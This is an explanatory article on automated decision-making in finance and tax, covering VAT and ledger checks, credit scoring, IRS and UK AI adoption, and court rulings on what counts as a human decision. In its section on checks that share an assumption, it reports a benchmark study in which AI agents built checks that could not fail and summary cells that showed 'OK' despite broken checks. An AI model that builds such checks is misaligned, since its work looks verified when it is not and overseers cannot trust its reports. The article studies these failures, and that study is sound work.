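# Automated Decisions in Finance and Tax: Decision Support, Decision Making and Human Accountability

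## How finance and tax work is automated and checked

Automated decision-making in finance and tax uses software to determine what clerks, accountants, loan officers and tax inspectors used to determine by hand, such as which tax rate applies to a sale, whether a borrower gets a loan and whether a refund goes out. Some of this software is decades old and follows rules that programmers wrote, while some is recent artificial intelligence (AI) that can read a contract or work through a task with many steps. Organisations test their software's results before relying on them. Tax authorities, financial supervisors and courts may later examine the same results by their own standards and reject them.

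### One sale, from invoice to tax audit

Suppose a British furniture company sells desks to an office for £1,000 before tax. The company must add value added tax (VAT), which businesses collect from customers for the state. The standard rate is 20%, so the invoice comes to £1,200. The company's billing software builds the invoice from the order and takes the VAT rate from a code attached to the product. A person chose that code when the company first listed the desk, perhaps years ago.

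*The AI conundrum* (2026), an article for tax professionals in Tax Adviser, describes how the buyer's software processes an invoice. Text recognition and machine learning capture and classify the document, then a rules engine applies a VAT code and sends anything unusual to a person.

Meanwhile, the seller's software posts the sale to the ledger, the company's central record of what it owns, owes, earns and spends. Companies use double-entry bookkeeping, which records every transaction as a debit in at least one account and a credit in at least one other. Total debits must equal total credits. The entry for the desks looks like this.

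| Account | Debit | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Owed by the customer | £1,200 | |
| Sales income | | £1,000 |
| VAT owed to the tax authority | | £200 |
| Total | £1,200 | £1,200 |

When the customer pays, the company reconciles its ledger with its bank statement by comparing the two line by line. Software pairs most payments with invoices by amount, date and reference number. If the customer sends only £1,150 because one desk arrived scratched, the software finds no match, and an accountant has to work out why and decide whether to chase the missing £50 or write it off.

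At the end of the quarter, the software adds up the VAT on sales and subtracts the VAT the company paid on its purchases. If the company bought these desks from a manufacturer for £600 plus £120 VAT, it owes £80 on the sale. A finance manager looks over the totals and approves the return, and the software sends it to HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority.

HMRC accepts most returns without looking at the invoices behind them. It picks some for inquiry, partly by computer, and an inspector may then ask to see an invoice and the reason for its tax code. HMRC can generally correct a VAT return for four years after the period it covers, or for twenty years if the error was deliberate. A return for the quarter ending in March 2026 therefore stays open to correction until at least March 2030.

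### One loan, from data to approval

An applicant asks a bank for £10,000 over four years. Software gathers the application form and a file from a credit reference agency, a company that keeps records of people's debts and repayments. A scoring model then turns these data into an estimated probability of default, the chance that the borrower will stop repaying. Many lenders use logistic regression for this. The model adds up weighted facts about the applicant into a total, *z*, and converts the total into a probability:

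*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

In an invented model, *z* starts at −3.6, rises by 0.9 if the applicant missed a payment in the past year, and rises by twice the share of income that goes on debts. An applicant who missed no payments and spends 30% of income on debts has *z* = −3.0 and a default probability of 4.7%. If the same applicant had missed a payment, *z* would be −2.1 and the probability 10.9%.

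The number alone approves nobody. The bank also needs a policy, say to approve below 5%, refuse above 15% and send everyone in between to an underwriter, an employee who judges loan applications. Under that policy the applicant with the clean record can have the money within minutes, and no one at the bank has looked at the case. The applicant with the missed payment waits for an underwriter, who can read the file, telephone, and perhaps learn that the payment failed during a change of bank. (Whether a glance at a score is enough to make the outcome a human decision in law is a harder matter.)

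The instant approval also relied on human judgement, but at an earlier stage. Analysts estimated the weights from past loans, and a committee chose the cut-offs for thousands of applicants at once. They will find out how well they chose as borrowers repay or default over the next four years.

### Fixed rules, statistical models and AI agents

The VAT code for the desk is set by a fixed rule, an instruction that a person has written out in full: if the product is a desk and the buyer is in Britain, charge 20%. The same input always gives the same output, and an auditor can read the rule to check what it does. If Parliament changes the rate and nobody edits the rule, every later invoice that relies on it will use the old rate.

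To build a statistical model, such as the loan score, analysts estimate the relation between facts and outcome from past cases instead of writing it out themselves. The model produces a probability, which can be accurate on average across a large group but misleading about a particular person. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has used basic data analytics to select returns for audit for decades, according to PYMNTS's *IRS Expands AI Use as Staffing Gaps Raise Risk*. Its best-known score, the Discriminant Function (DIF) score, estimates how likely an audit is to change a return, based on past results for similar returns. Newer machine-learning models may have millions of weights, compared with three in the invented loan model, so banks find it harder to explain a refusal to the applicant.

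An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as email search or access to a ledger. To resolve the £50 difference on the desks, an agent could search the company's correspondence, find the complaint about the scratch, draft a credit note and, if the company permits it, post the correction. No programmer specified these steps, and the agent might take different ones on a second run. The company therefore controls the agent mainly through permissions, which limit the systems it can open and determine whether it can post an entry or only propose one.

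The IRS began using AI agents in its legal, appeals and taxpayer-advocate offices in November 2025, according to Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025). Their tasks include summarising cases and searching files. This is decision support, in which a person weighs the output and can reject it before anything takes effect. However, an official who works from a summary depends on what the agent included.

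Working systems mix these kinds. In the loan example a statistical model produced the 4.7%, and a fixed rule approved the loan.

### Checks inside the organisation

An internal check is any test that an organisation runs on its own outputs. Double entry is one such check. If the software had posted £1,200 to the customer's account and only £1,000 to the other side, the totals would have disagreed and the ledger software would have rejected the entry. Reconciliation is a stronger check because it compares the ledger with a bank statement, which comes from outside the company. Validation rules test individual incoming items, for example that the invoice date falls within the quarter or that the VAT equals 20% of the price. All of these checks are easy enough to run on every transaction. They mostly test whether figures agree with one another, so a product with the wrong tax code can pass them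 all.

A model needs a different test, because nobody knows on the day of the loan whether a default risk estimate of 4.7% is correct. Analysts hold back some past loans when they build the model, then compare its estimates with how many of those borrowers defaulted. If the model gave 2,000 of them a 5% risk, about 100 should have defaulted. If 180 did, the model understates risk, and the bank's cut-off lets through borrowers the bank meant to send to an underwriter. Large banks usually give this testing to a team that did not build the model.

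Testing is harder when the bank has bought the model from someone else. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervise British financial firms, covered this in a 2026 survey that about 100 firms completed in full. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), relays the results from a Financial Times report. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of such third-party systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. These figures are self-reported, and few firms have a reason to exaggerate how little they understand.

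Records of testing can also be incomplete where an organisation does the work itself. In September 2026 the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, the watchdog for the IRS, published a report on the agency's handling of AI risk. Bracken (2026) reported in *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* that four of the five AI uses the watchdog counted had no testing documentation. IRS managers told the watchdog that they had checked the data but had not made written procedures a priority. Five is a small number, and missing documentation does not prove that the IRS skipped the tests, but it leaves the agency with little evidence to show outsiders.

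Two further checks, sign-off and internal audit, depend on people. In a sign-off, a named person approves a return, a payment or a set of accounts before it goes out. *The AI conundrum* extends this to AI, proposing that every decision AI supports should have a named human owner. Internal audit is a department that stays out of daily operations and reports to the board. Its staff sample transactions to examine whether the other checks ran as the organisation says they did.

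### Reviewers outside the organisation

In a regulatory review, an outside body examines a result against the law and the evidence, and can reject it even if it passed every internal check. A tax authority can recalculate the tax and add interest and penalties. A financial supervisor can fine a bank or order it to compensate customers. Courts hear appeals against both kinds of decision. Public auditors also review government agencies, as the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) does with federal agencies for Congress.

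Much of the checking happens long after filing. The IRS generally has three years after a taxpayer files to assess more tax, six if the return leaves out a large part of the taxpayer's income, and no limit in cases of fraud. The audit itself takes from several months to years, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS CEO Promises Audits of Wealthy as Democrats Slam Worker Cuts* (2026). By then the company may have replaced the software, and the employee who chose the tax code may have left. Tax Adviser therefore recommends storing the inputs, the model version and the reasoning behind each decision, so that a company can reconstruct its treatment of a single transaction years later.

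### How far automation has gone

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March 2026 audit of the IRS, gives the most detailed public count of AI uses at a tax authority. The IRS listed 10 uses in August 2022 and 126 in June 2025. Part of the increase came from late reporting, since GAO identified 43 uses that the IRS had begun before August 2022 but did not list until 2023 or later. But the IRS started 84 of the 126 between June 2022 and June 2025, so most of the increase came from new uses. GAO also learned of several AI tools for building criminal cases that were not on the list.

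In June 2025 the IRS was still developing 77 (61%) of the 126 uses on the list. Treasury's public inventory includes fewer IRS uses (61, according to FedScoop) because agencies may leave out sensitive and research uses. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the number of IRS uses had risen into the hundreds by September 2026 and that the agency had not yet assessed the risks in some cases.

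Most IRS systems that look for fraud and underpayment supply a risk score or recommendation, and an official then decides whether to open an audit or investigation. IRS policy still classifies these systems as "high-impact", a category that covers AI that "informs or influences whether a taxpayer will be subject to audit", as quoted in Money.

GAO found two fraud systems that act without prior human review. One decides whether to give relief to taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had earlier marked as at risk of identity theft. The other holds refunds on returns that may involve identity theft until an employee reviews the risk factors and decides whether to release the money.

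British figures count firms rather than individual systems. Among financial firms that answered the regulators' survey, 58% used AI in 2022 and 75% in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The figure was 86% in the survey published on 26 October 2026, according to Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026).

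It is less clear how much of this AI makes decisions. According to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*, firms in the 2024 survey reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses and described 24% of those as semi-autonomous. In 2026, according to 凤凰网, 80% of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to execute trades within the next year. However, the 2% is a share of firms, and a single large bank can put millions of payments or applications through one system. The figure also covers only agents, so it excludes older software such as the loan rule above, which approves people without human review and which few firms would consider autonomous.

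Someone chose the desk's tax code, the cut-offs for the loan and the conditions for holding a refund. Diana Mugambi, a finance manager at the energy company GE Vernova, argues that automation moves such judgements into the program, where colleagues find them harder to challenge, while the chief financial officer still signs the accounts and is responsible for them. The law blog Regulation Tomorrow reports that Britain's House of Commons Treasury Committee has asked the FCA to spell out what senior managers are accountable for when AI causes harm. Each step in the sale and the loan raises two separate questions, whether a machine may decide it and who is accountable when the machine is wrong. A country could let software approve loans and still hold a named director accountable for each one, or it could require a person to approve each loan but hold nobody accountable for the score that person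 sees.

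## When a system advises and when it decides

A bank's software estimates a loan applicant's probability of default at 10.9%, and an underwriter clicks "refuse" without reading the file. The bank's records show a decision by a named employee, but the outcome for the applicant would have been the same if the software had sent the refusal itself.

In decision support, a person weighs the system's output and can reject it. An automated decision takes effect without a person having weighed the case, even if the paperwork records a human decision. Weighing a case means considering whether the output is right for it, for example by reading the file or comparing the score with other evidence. By this definition, the refusal above is an automated decision. If the underwriter telephones the next applicant, considers the answers and then refuses, that refusal is a human decision supported by the software.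 The distinction therefore applies to single cases, and the same system can be involved in both kinds of decision.

Organisations can be wrong about whether their systems advise or decide. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), spoke to 30 employers about recruitment software between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. This is a small sample from another field, but software that filters job applicants by score works much like software that filters borrowers. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organisations are inconsistent in how they involve people.

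### A working test

A practical test is whether the person can change the outcome by disagreeing, and whether they ever do. An employee who cannot reject an output only passes it on. The same may be true of an employee who can reject outputs but never does, although those outputs may all have been correct.

A tax officer's approval rate alone does not show whether the officer weighs the cases. If an officer approves 999 of 1,000 corrections that a program proposes, the one rejection may have caught the program's only mistake, or the program may have made 50 mistakes and the officer approved at least 49 of them. Even an officer who rejects nothing could be careful, because a program that errs once in 1,000 cases on average will make no errors in about 37% of batches of 1,000 (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37).

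The tax authority therefore needs other evidence. A second officer could recheck 100 of the approved cases in depth, and if five are wrong, about 50 of the 999 probably are. The authority can also check how long officers spend on each case. An officer who clears 1,000 cases in an eight-hour day spends about 29 seconds on each, which is too little if a return takes four minutes to read. Officers also need to record their reasons for rejections, because otherwise a manager could make the record look better by telling them to reject 2% of cases.

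A fixed cut-off is easier to classify. Suppose a bank refuses everyone with a default probability above 15% but has an employee confirm each refusal. The employee must refuse even after finding an error in the score, so the refusals are automated decisions however carefully the employee reads the files. The committee that chose 15% did not decide these cases either, because it set a policy without seeing the files. If the employee can send a file to a manager who sometimes approves the loan, the applicants whose files they consider get a human decision.

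Other systems act unless someone objects. Suppose a bank's software flags 400 suspicious payments a day and cancels them at 5 p.m. unless an analyst releases them. If the analysts have time to open only 60, they decide those cases, and the software alone cancels the other 340, even though an analyst could have released any of them. A customer may complain the next day and get a human review, but by then the payment has failed. A single process can also include both automated and human decisions, as when IRS software holds a refund and an employee later releases it.

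Courts and legislatures have drawn the line in different places, partly because they were settling different disputes.

### The letter that nobody read

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office (ATO) $1,156,787.72, made up of about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest for late payment. His accountant asked the ATO to waive all the interest. The ATO gave the request to an officer, who discussed a payment arrangement with Pintarich and the accountant. On 8 December the officer keyed some details into a computer template, and the system generated and sent a letter that the officer had not read. In the letter the ATO agreed to accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, "inclusive of an estimated general interest charge (GIC) amount". Pintarich showed the letter to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The ATO later told him it had sent the letter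 in error, and in 2016 it waived only a small part of the interest.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered whether the letter was a decision to waive the interest. If it was, the ATO had already used its power and could not use it again. The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with Pintarich that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But they ruled against him, holding that a decision to waive interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of that conclusion. The officer had concluded only that Pintarich could have more time to pay. He had not reached a conclusion about the interest because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to waive so much.

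Justice Kerr, dissenting, would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. In his view the case was no different from one in which an officer dictates a letter, gets it back with the wrong contents and signs it unread. He thought that letting officials disown such a letter by pointing to what they had been thinking would undermine administrative law. He wrote that the usual expectation of a human mental process "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

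Nobody had considered whether to waive the interest, so the waiver would count as an automated decision under the definition above. From the same fact, the majority concluded that there was no decision. Pintarich bore the cost of the ATO's error, and the majority accepted that this might seem unfair. However, the same reasoning could help a taxpayer who receives a computer-generated demand that no official has considered. The majority also said that its account of a decision might not suit every issue. It did not rule on whether the letter was a binding contract, because Pintarich had raised that argument too late.

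The majority thought that such a mismatch was "unlikely to arise very often". Huggins (2018) doubts this in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, citing a count of 29 provisions that allow computers to make decisions at 11 Australian federal agencies. These provisions also limit the ruling's reach, because a court has less reason to look for a mental process where a statute treats the computer's output as the agency's decision. In October 2018, Australia's High Court refused to hear a further appeal.

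### Penalties without a supervisor

American tax law can make a penalty easier to impose when no person determines it. Under section 6751(b) of the tax code, the IRS cannot impose most penalties unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who determined the penalty approves it in writing. Congress passed the rule in 1998 to stop agents from using unjustified penalties as bargaining chips in settlement talks. The rule exempts any penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means".

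Craig and Maria Walquist's case tested that exemption. They reported $94,114 of income for 2014, left out $1,215 of unemployment pay, and deducted $87,648 as a "Remand for Lawful Money Reduction", which has no basis in tax law. An IRS program compared their return with outside records and calculated that they owed another $13,832. It added a 20% penalty of $2,766.40 and sent them a letter giving them 30 days to respond. When they did not reply, it sent a formal notice of the debt. No IRS examiner reviewed the penalty before the notice went out.

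In an opinion that appears in Tax Notes' *Tax Court Upholds Deficiencies, Imposes Frivolous Argument Penalty* (2019), the Tax Court held that the penalty for understating tax did not need a supervisor's approval. Judge Lauber reasoned that the penalty is a matter of arithmetic. It applies when a person understates their tax by more than $5,000 or 10% of the correct amount, whichever is greater, and the rate is 20%. He also reasoned that no one could have used the penalty as a bargaining chip, because no one at the IRS had looked at it.

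This reasoning is strongest for a set charge for lateness, such as the one for a company's late return in the US Tax Court's *152 TC No 8*. It is weaker for the Walquists' kind of penalty, because taxpayers can avoid it by showing reasonable cause, and a program that compares figures cannot tell whether they had reasonable cause. It is weaker still in a later case reported in Tax Notes' *No Approval Required for Automatically Calculated Penalty*, where the court applied the exemption to a penalty under section 6721(e), which punishes intentional disregard of reporting duties. Intent cannot be calculated, but a program had determined the penalty after the taxpayer failed to answer a letter.

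The IRS's *Rules for Supervisory Approval of Penalties* (2024), in force since 23 December 2024, define when a penalty counts as automatically calculated and is therefore exempt from supervisory approval. A penalty qualifies if an IRS program automatically generates the notice that proposes it. It loses this status if the taxpayer challenges the penalty or the underlying tax and an employee considers the challenge before the IRS imposes the penalty. A reply that only asks for more time does not trigger the need for approval.

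During the consultation, one commenter warned that the IRS could ignore a taxpayer's challenge and still treat the penalty as automatic. The IRS answered that its policy of giving taxpayers' evidence full and fair consideration should prevent this. It added that if no employee had determined the penalty, no one could get approval from "the (non-existent) individual's supervisor".

Removing the human therefore also removes the review. A $2,766.40 penalty needs a supervisor's written approval if an agent proposes it, but not if a program does. Taxpayers can involve a human by challenging the notice, but this is little help to someone who has moved house or does not understand the letter.

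Taxpayers whose penalties are automatic lose a second opinion in some cases and little more than a signature in others, depending on how carefully a supervisor would have reviewed the penalty. Under the 2024 rules, any writing intended as approval is enough, even without a signature. In one of the IRS's examples, a supervisor approves a penalty by signing a cover memo that sends the case to the appeals office. In *Computer Sciences Corporation*, the US Tax Court did not decide whether a supervisor's approval must show "reasoned decision making", because it found enough reasoning in the file.

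### A credit score as the decision

European law starts from the concern that a person may take part in a decision without influencing it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, applies when a decision about an individual rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on that person (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A refusal of credit counts as a significant effect. An organisation may make such a decision only if the person consents, a contract makes it necessary or a law authorises it.

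The word "solely" suggests that having a person confirm each result would be an easy way around the rule. A German dispute tested a version of this in which the person worked for a different company. SCHUFA, a credit agency, calculates scores and supplies them to lenders. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that a consumer who was refused credit based on such a score asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to erase data. SCHUFA argued that it had decided nothing, since lenders made their own decisions.

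In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) rejected this argument. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The judges relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. According to National Law Review's *CJEU Decides on Use of Automatically Generated Scoring Values* (2023), the score need not lead to refusal automatically, as long as it makes the applicant ineligible in practice. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection. A lender often cannot explain a score that another company calculated, and if calculating the score did not count as a decision, Article 22 would not have required the agency to explain it either.

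Like the second half of the working test, the CJEU's test depends on what lenders do with a score rather than on what they are free to do. But the judges did not quantify "strongly". If lenders refuse 95% of applicants with poor scores, they may be following the score blindly, or careful underwriters may be reading every file and usually agreeing with the score. The judges did not have to distinguish between these cases because they accepted the German court's account of the facts. They sent the case back to that court, which still had to decide whether German law validly permitted the scoring.

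### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how much the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, as in credit scoring.

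The consequences of failing the test have also changed. Before 5 February 2026, a decision could be unlawful because no person was involved. Organisations may now generally make such decisions if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decision and enable them to comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox, 2026) calls this a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

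LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), guidance from a London public-sector technology body and a law firm, separates two roles for human review. A review before the decision helps determine whether the decision is solely automated. Data protection law can also require a review, such as when an applicant asks for human intervention. If a bank's software refuses a loan and an employee reviews the refusal a week later, the employee may reverse it, but the original refusal was still automated.

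The Act does not specify how much involvement is meaningful, although ministers can settle this for particular kinds of case by regulation. According to Wiggin's *Automated decision-making* (2026), the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026 proposed to define a decision as "a conclusion or outcome reached after consideration or analysis" that may influence action or affect rights. This is much broader than the *Pintarich* majority's definition, because software can analyse a case without anything resembling a mental process.

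The same Act sets a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The opportunity has to exist, but nobody has to use it. If this test applied to the bank that cancels suspicious payments at 5 p.m., none of its 400 cancellations would count as entirely automated, not even the 340 that no analyst opened.

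### Acts reserved for a tax officer

A further question in British tax law was whether a computer may do what a statute tells an officer to do. Under the Taxes Management Act 1970, "an officer of the Board" gives a person notice to file a tax return. Without a valid notice, the person has no duty to file and so faces no penalty for filing late. Several taxpayers argued that a notice from HMRC's computers did not come from an officer.

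In 2019 a tribunal ruled that the law did not require a "flesh and blood" officer to issue the notice, according to Tax Insider's *Penalties*. The notice still had to go out under an officer's authority, and HMRC had to prove this if the taxpayer disputed it.

Parliament intervened with section 103 of the Finance Act 2020, which lets HMRC do anything that an officer can do under tax law, "whether by means involving the use of a computer or otherwise". The section counts as always having been in force, except for taxpayers who had won on this point before 11 March 2020. Jesse Norman, the responsible minister, told MPs that the changes "merely clarify legislation", according to TheyWorkForYou's record of the debate (2020).

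The change affected the outcome of Peter Marano's appeal. HMRC's records showed that it had sent him a notice to file in April 2013. He did not file on time, and in March 2017 HMRC assessed £5,744,219 in tax and a late-filing penalty of £574,422. Its evidence for the notice and the penalties was computer records, which did not show that an officer had been involved. A tribunal said that it would have allowed Marano's appeal under the earlier case law. But section 103 applied retrospectively, and the Court of Appeal held in *Peter Marano v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2024) that HMRC no longer had to prove an officer's involvement, only that the notice came from HMRC.

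It is less clear how far section 103 covers AI. Travers Smith's *Section 103* (2020), a law firm's analysis, read it as permission for HMRC to use AI. Lady Justice Asplin took the opposite view in *Marano*, writing that the section "is not intended to authorise the use of artificial intelligence". Both sides had agreed that HMRC had no computers that made decisions themselves, so the appeal did not depend on whether the section covers AI. She added that the court was not deciding whether the section would allow a process with no human involvement.

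Nathwani (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration*, points to powers that seem to need a human mind. An officer who closes an inquiry into a return must state in the notice whether, in the officer's opinion, the return needs amending. An officer may also correct a return if they have reason to believe something in it is wrong. A program can apply a £100 late-filing penalty without holding any opinion or belief, but it is doubtful whether it can have an opinion about a tax return.

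Having an officer review the output does not fully solve this problem. Nathwani argues that if the model is too opaque to explain, the officer can only guess why it reached its result, and so signs an opinion without knowing its basis. Nathwani therefore recommends that Parliament legislate expressly for AI in tax decisions and specify where HMRC may not use it.

### One penalty under each test

Suppose a tax authority's program compares a return with bank records, finds undeclared interest and proposes a penalty of 500. An officer sees the taxpayer's name and the amount, and approves the penalty after four seconds without opening the return. The officer could have rejected it but has approved 999 of the last 1,000 proposals. In a second version, the program sends the penalty notice itself. No court has ruled on these facts, so the answers below come from applying each test, and they assume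 that each law covers the penalty.

| Test | The officer approves in four seconds | The program sends the notice itself |
|---|---|---|
| Working test | Automated decision, because nobody weighed this case | Automated decision |
| *Pintarich* majority | Probably a decision, because the officer meant to approve a penalty | No decision, unless a statute gives the program's act that effect |
| Justice Kerr's dissent | A decision | Probably a decision, if this is how the agency normally works |
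| Section 6751(b) | A supervisor must probably approve it in writing | No approval, unless the taxpayer challenges it and an employee considers the challenge |
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Probably an automated decision, because the officer almost always follows the program | Automated decision |
| UK Act of 2025 | Probably solely automated, so safeguards apply | Solely automated, so safeguards apply |
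| UK test for the intelligence services | Not entirely automated | Entirely automated, if nobody had a chance to intervene |
| Section 103, Finance Act 2020 | Valid | Valid if the program follows fixed rules; unclear if it uses AI |

The officer's four seconds make no difference under the working test and probably none under Article 22 or the UK Act of 2025. They matter most under section 6751(b), where they trigger a requirement for a supervisor's approval that would not otherwise apply. The tests therefore give organisations opposite incentives. A European lender has a reason to add a person at the end of the process to avoid Article 22, whereas the IRS can avoid the approval requirement by removing the person. The CJEU has limited the first strategy by looking at how heavily the lender relies on the score. Some commenters on the IRS rules wanted to limit the second by requiring approval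 for certain penalties even when a program proposes them. The IRS declined, replying that whether it should automate a penalty was outside the scope of the rules.

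## How a wrong output passes internal checks

Most internal checks only compare figures with one another, so accounts can be consistent throughout and still be wrong in law or in fact. More checks of the same kind will not find such a mistake.

### One tax code behind every figure

Suppose a British shop takes £50,000 in a quarter from a chocolate-covered snack. Britain charges VAT at 0% on cakes but at the standard rate of 20% on chocolate-covered biscuits. When the shop first stocked the snack, an employee entered it in the software as a cake. The ledger therefore shows £50,000 of sales and no VAT, and the bank statement shows £50,000 received. The software fills in the VAT return from the ledger, so the return also reports £50,000 of sales and no VAT.

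HMRC later examines the return and decides the snack is a biscuit. Shop prices include VAT, so the takings are 1.2 times the price before tax, and the VAT is 0.2/1.2, or one sixth, of the takings. The shop should have paid £8,333, and only £41,667 was its own income. It cannot ask thousands of customers for the difference, so it has to pay the tax itself, along with interest and possibly a penalty.

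The table shows how the shop's checks come out with the tax code it used and with the code HMRC considers right.

| Check | With the 0% code | With the 20% code |
|---|---|---|
| Debits equal credits | £50,000 = £50,000 | £50,000 = £41,667 + £8,333 |
| Ledger receipts equal bank receipts | £50,000 = £50,000 | £50,000 = £50,000 |
| VAT account equals sales times the product's rate | £0 = 0% of £50,000 | £8,333 = 20% of £41,667 |
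| VAT return equals ledger | £0 = £0 | £8,333 = £8,333 |

Every check passes in both columns, so none of them can show which column is right. The same holds for any rate. If the takings are *T* and the rate is *r*, sales before tax are *T*/(1 + *r*), the VAT is *rT*/(1 + *r*), and the two always add up to *T*. The bank statement comes from outside the shop, but it records only how much customers paid, not how much of that was tax. A comparison with the previous quarter would not help either, because the shop used the same code then. (Whether a manager would notice the error before signing the return is a separate question.)

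To find the error, the shop needs evidence that does not depend on its own tax code, such as the wholesaler's invoice. If the wholesaler charged 20% VAT on the snack, someone outside the shop has classified it as a biscuit. Software could flag every product the shop buys at one rate and sells at another. But the wholesaler may have made the same mistake, in which case someone has to compare the snack with the legal definition.

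### Checks that share an assumption

An AI agent that writes its own checks can repeat the shop's error. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested about 20 agents on building financial models from scratch, using a benchmark called MBABench-2.0. The agents often built checks from their own calculations. In one task, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years. An average always lies within that range, so the check could not fail, however poor the forecast.

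Some workbooks also had a summary cell that was supposed to show whether all the checks had passed. In one, the formula counted the cells that showed "FAIL" and displayed "OK" if there were none. When a check itself broke, its cell showed an error code instead of "FAIL", so the summary still displayed "OK". In dozens of workbooks from several agents, Poeltl and colleagues found summary cells that showed "OK" despite broken checks.

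Consistency checks work well on errors that change one figure but leave related figures unchanged. In *TreasuryQA Bench*, Tambi, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents questions about scanned US Treasury records. One question was about the balance in the states' unemployment accounts in June 1945, which was $6,679,298,407.45. An 8 in the scan is faint and looks like a 6, and in 16 of 30 attempts the agents gave a figure that was $2,000 too low. Subtracting withdrawals from receipts, both listed on the same page, gives the right balance, as does subtracting the railroad workers' account from the total for all accounts. A reader who did either calculation would have caught the mistake because the misread digit did not alter the other figures, whereas the shop's tax code altered all the related figures together.

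Asking the same agent again does not reliably catch a wrong answer. The ten agents in this test tried each of the 70 questions three times. In 72 of the 700 pairs of agent and question, the agent gave the same wrong number every time. A company that accepted any answer its agent gave three times in a row would have accepted all 72.

Checking outputs with a second AI model may not help much either. Tambi and colleagues gave a language model the correct answers and had it grade the agents' replies. The model marked 32 wrong answers as correct, most of them one digit off. For the official grading, they instead used a short program that accepts a number only if it falls within a narrow range.

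### Records that never arrive

A check can examine only the records that reach it. Two British banks paid fines in 2024 over systems that ran for years on incomplete input.

Metro Bank switched on an automated system in June 2016 to monitor its customers' transactions for signs of money laundering. By December 2020 the bank had failed to monitor more than 60 million transactions worth over £51 billion, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024). That was about 6% of its transactions by number and 7.6% by value.

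Most of the gap came from a mismatch between two dates. A program copied records of customers, accounts and transactions from the bank's database into the monitoring system. If a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the account record carried a date stamp one day after the processing day. The program looked for a stamp from one day before, so it left the account out. The transactions arrived, but the monitoring system rejected them because it had no record of the account, and it kept rejecting them until the account record changed for some other reason. The error affected about 166,000 accounts and more than 46 million transactions.

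Checking the system's alerts would not have exposed this, because the system could not raise alerts for the missing transactions. The bank needed to compare the records in its database with those in the monitoring system, which it did not do until July 2019. It introduced a daily count only in December 2020, comparing the number of records sent with the total accepted and rejected. Those figures would still match if the system rejected a million transactions, so the bank also has to monitor the number of rejections. After it corrected the date error, rejected transactions fell from 1,352,665 in July 2019 to 438 in August.

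Some employees had seen the problem earlier. In January 2018 a financial crime committee agreed to review the rejected records, but the item was removed from the final minutes because there was "no context". An internal report that April warned that a record that failed to extract might "fail silently". The committee did not return to the subject until April 2019, after staff testing a software upgrade had found the date error.

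Metro's later review of the missed transactions left out more than 1,400 customers because of a coding error, which an internal audit discovered. The review eventually led to 153 new reports of suspicious activity. Metro had already filed 1,403 reports on customers in the review, so it had noticed some suspicious customers despite the missed transactions. The FCA fined the bank £16,675,200.

British banks compare their customers with a government list of people and organisations under financial sanctions. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) to Starling, a bank that works through a phone app, describes a wrong setting in the bank's software that lasted from July 2017 to January 2023. The software received the customer records but compared them only with listed people who had British citizenship or residence. These made up 39 of the 3,088 people and organisations on the list, or 1.3%.

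Starling found the fault during a review, which showed that the software had raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers for seven months. A lack of alerts could mean that no customer resembled anyone on the list, or that the software was checking customers against almost none of the names on it. The bank had no figures on alert volumes that would have prompted someone to investigate. When it corrected the setting and screened its 3.5 million customers again, the software raised about 48,000 alerts. An alert is only a possible match, but Starling found that at least one sanctioned person had opened an account.

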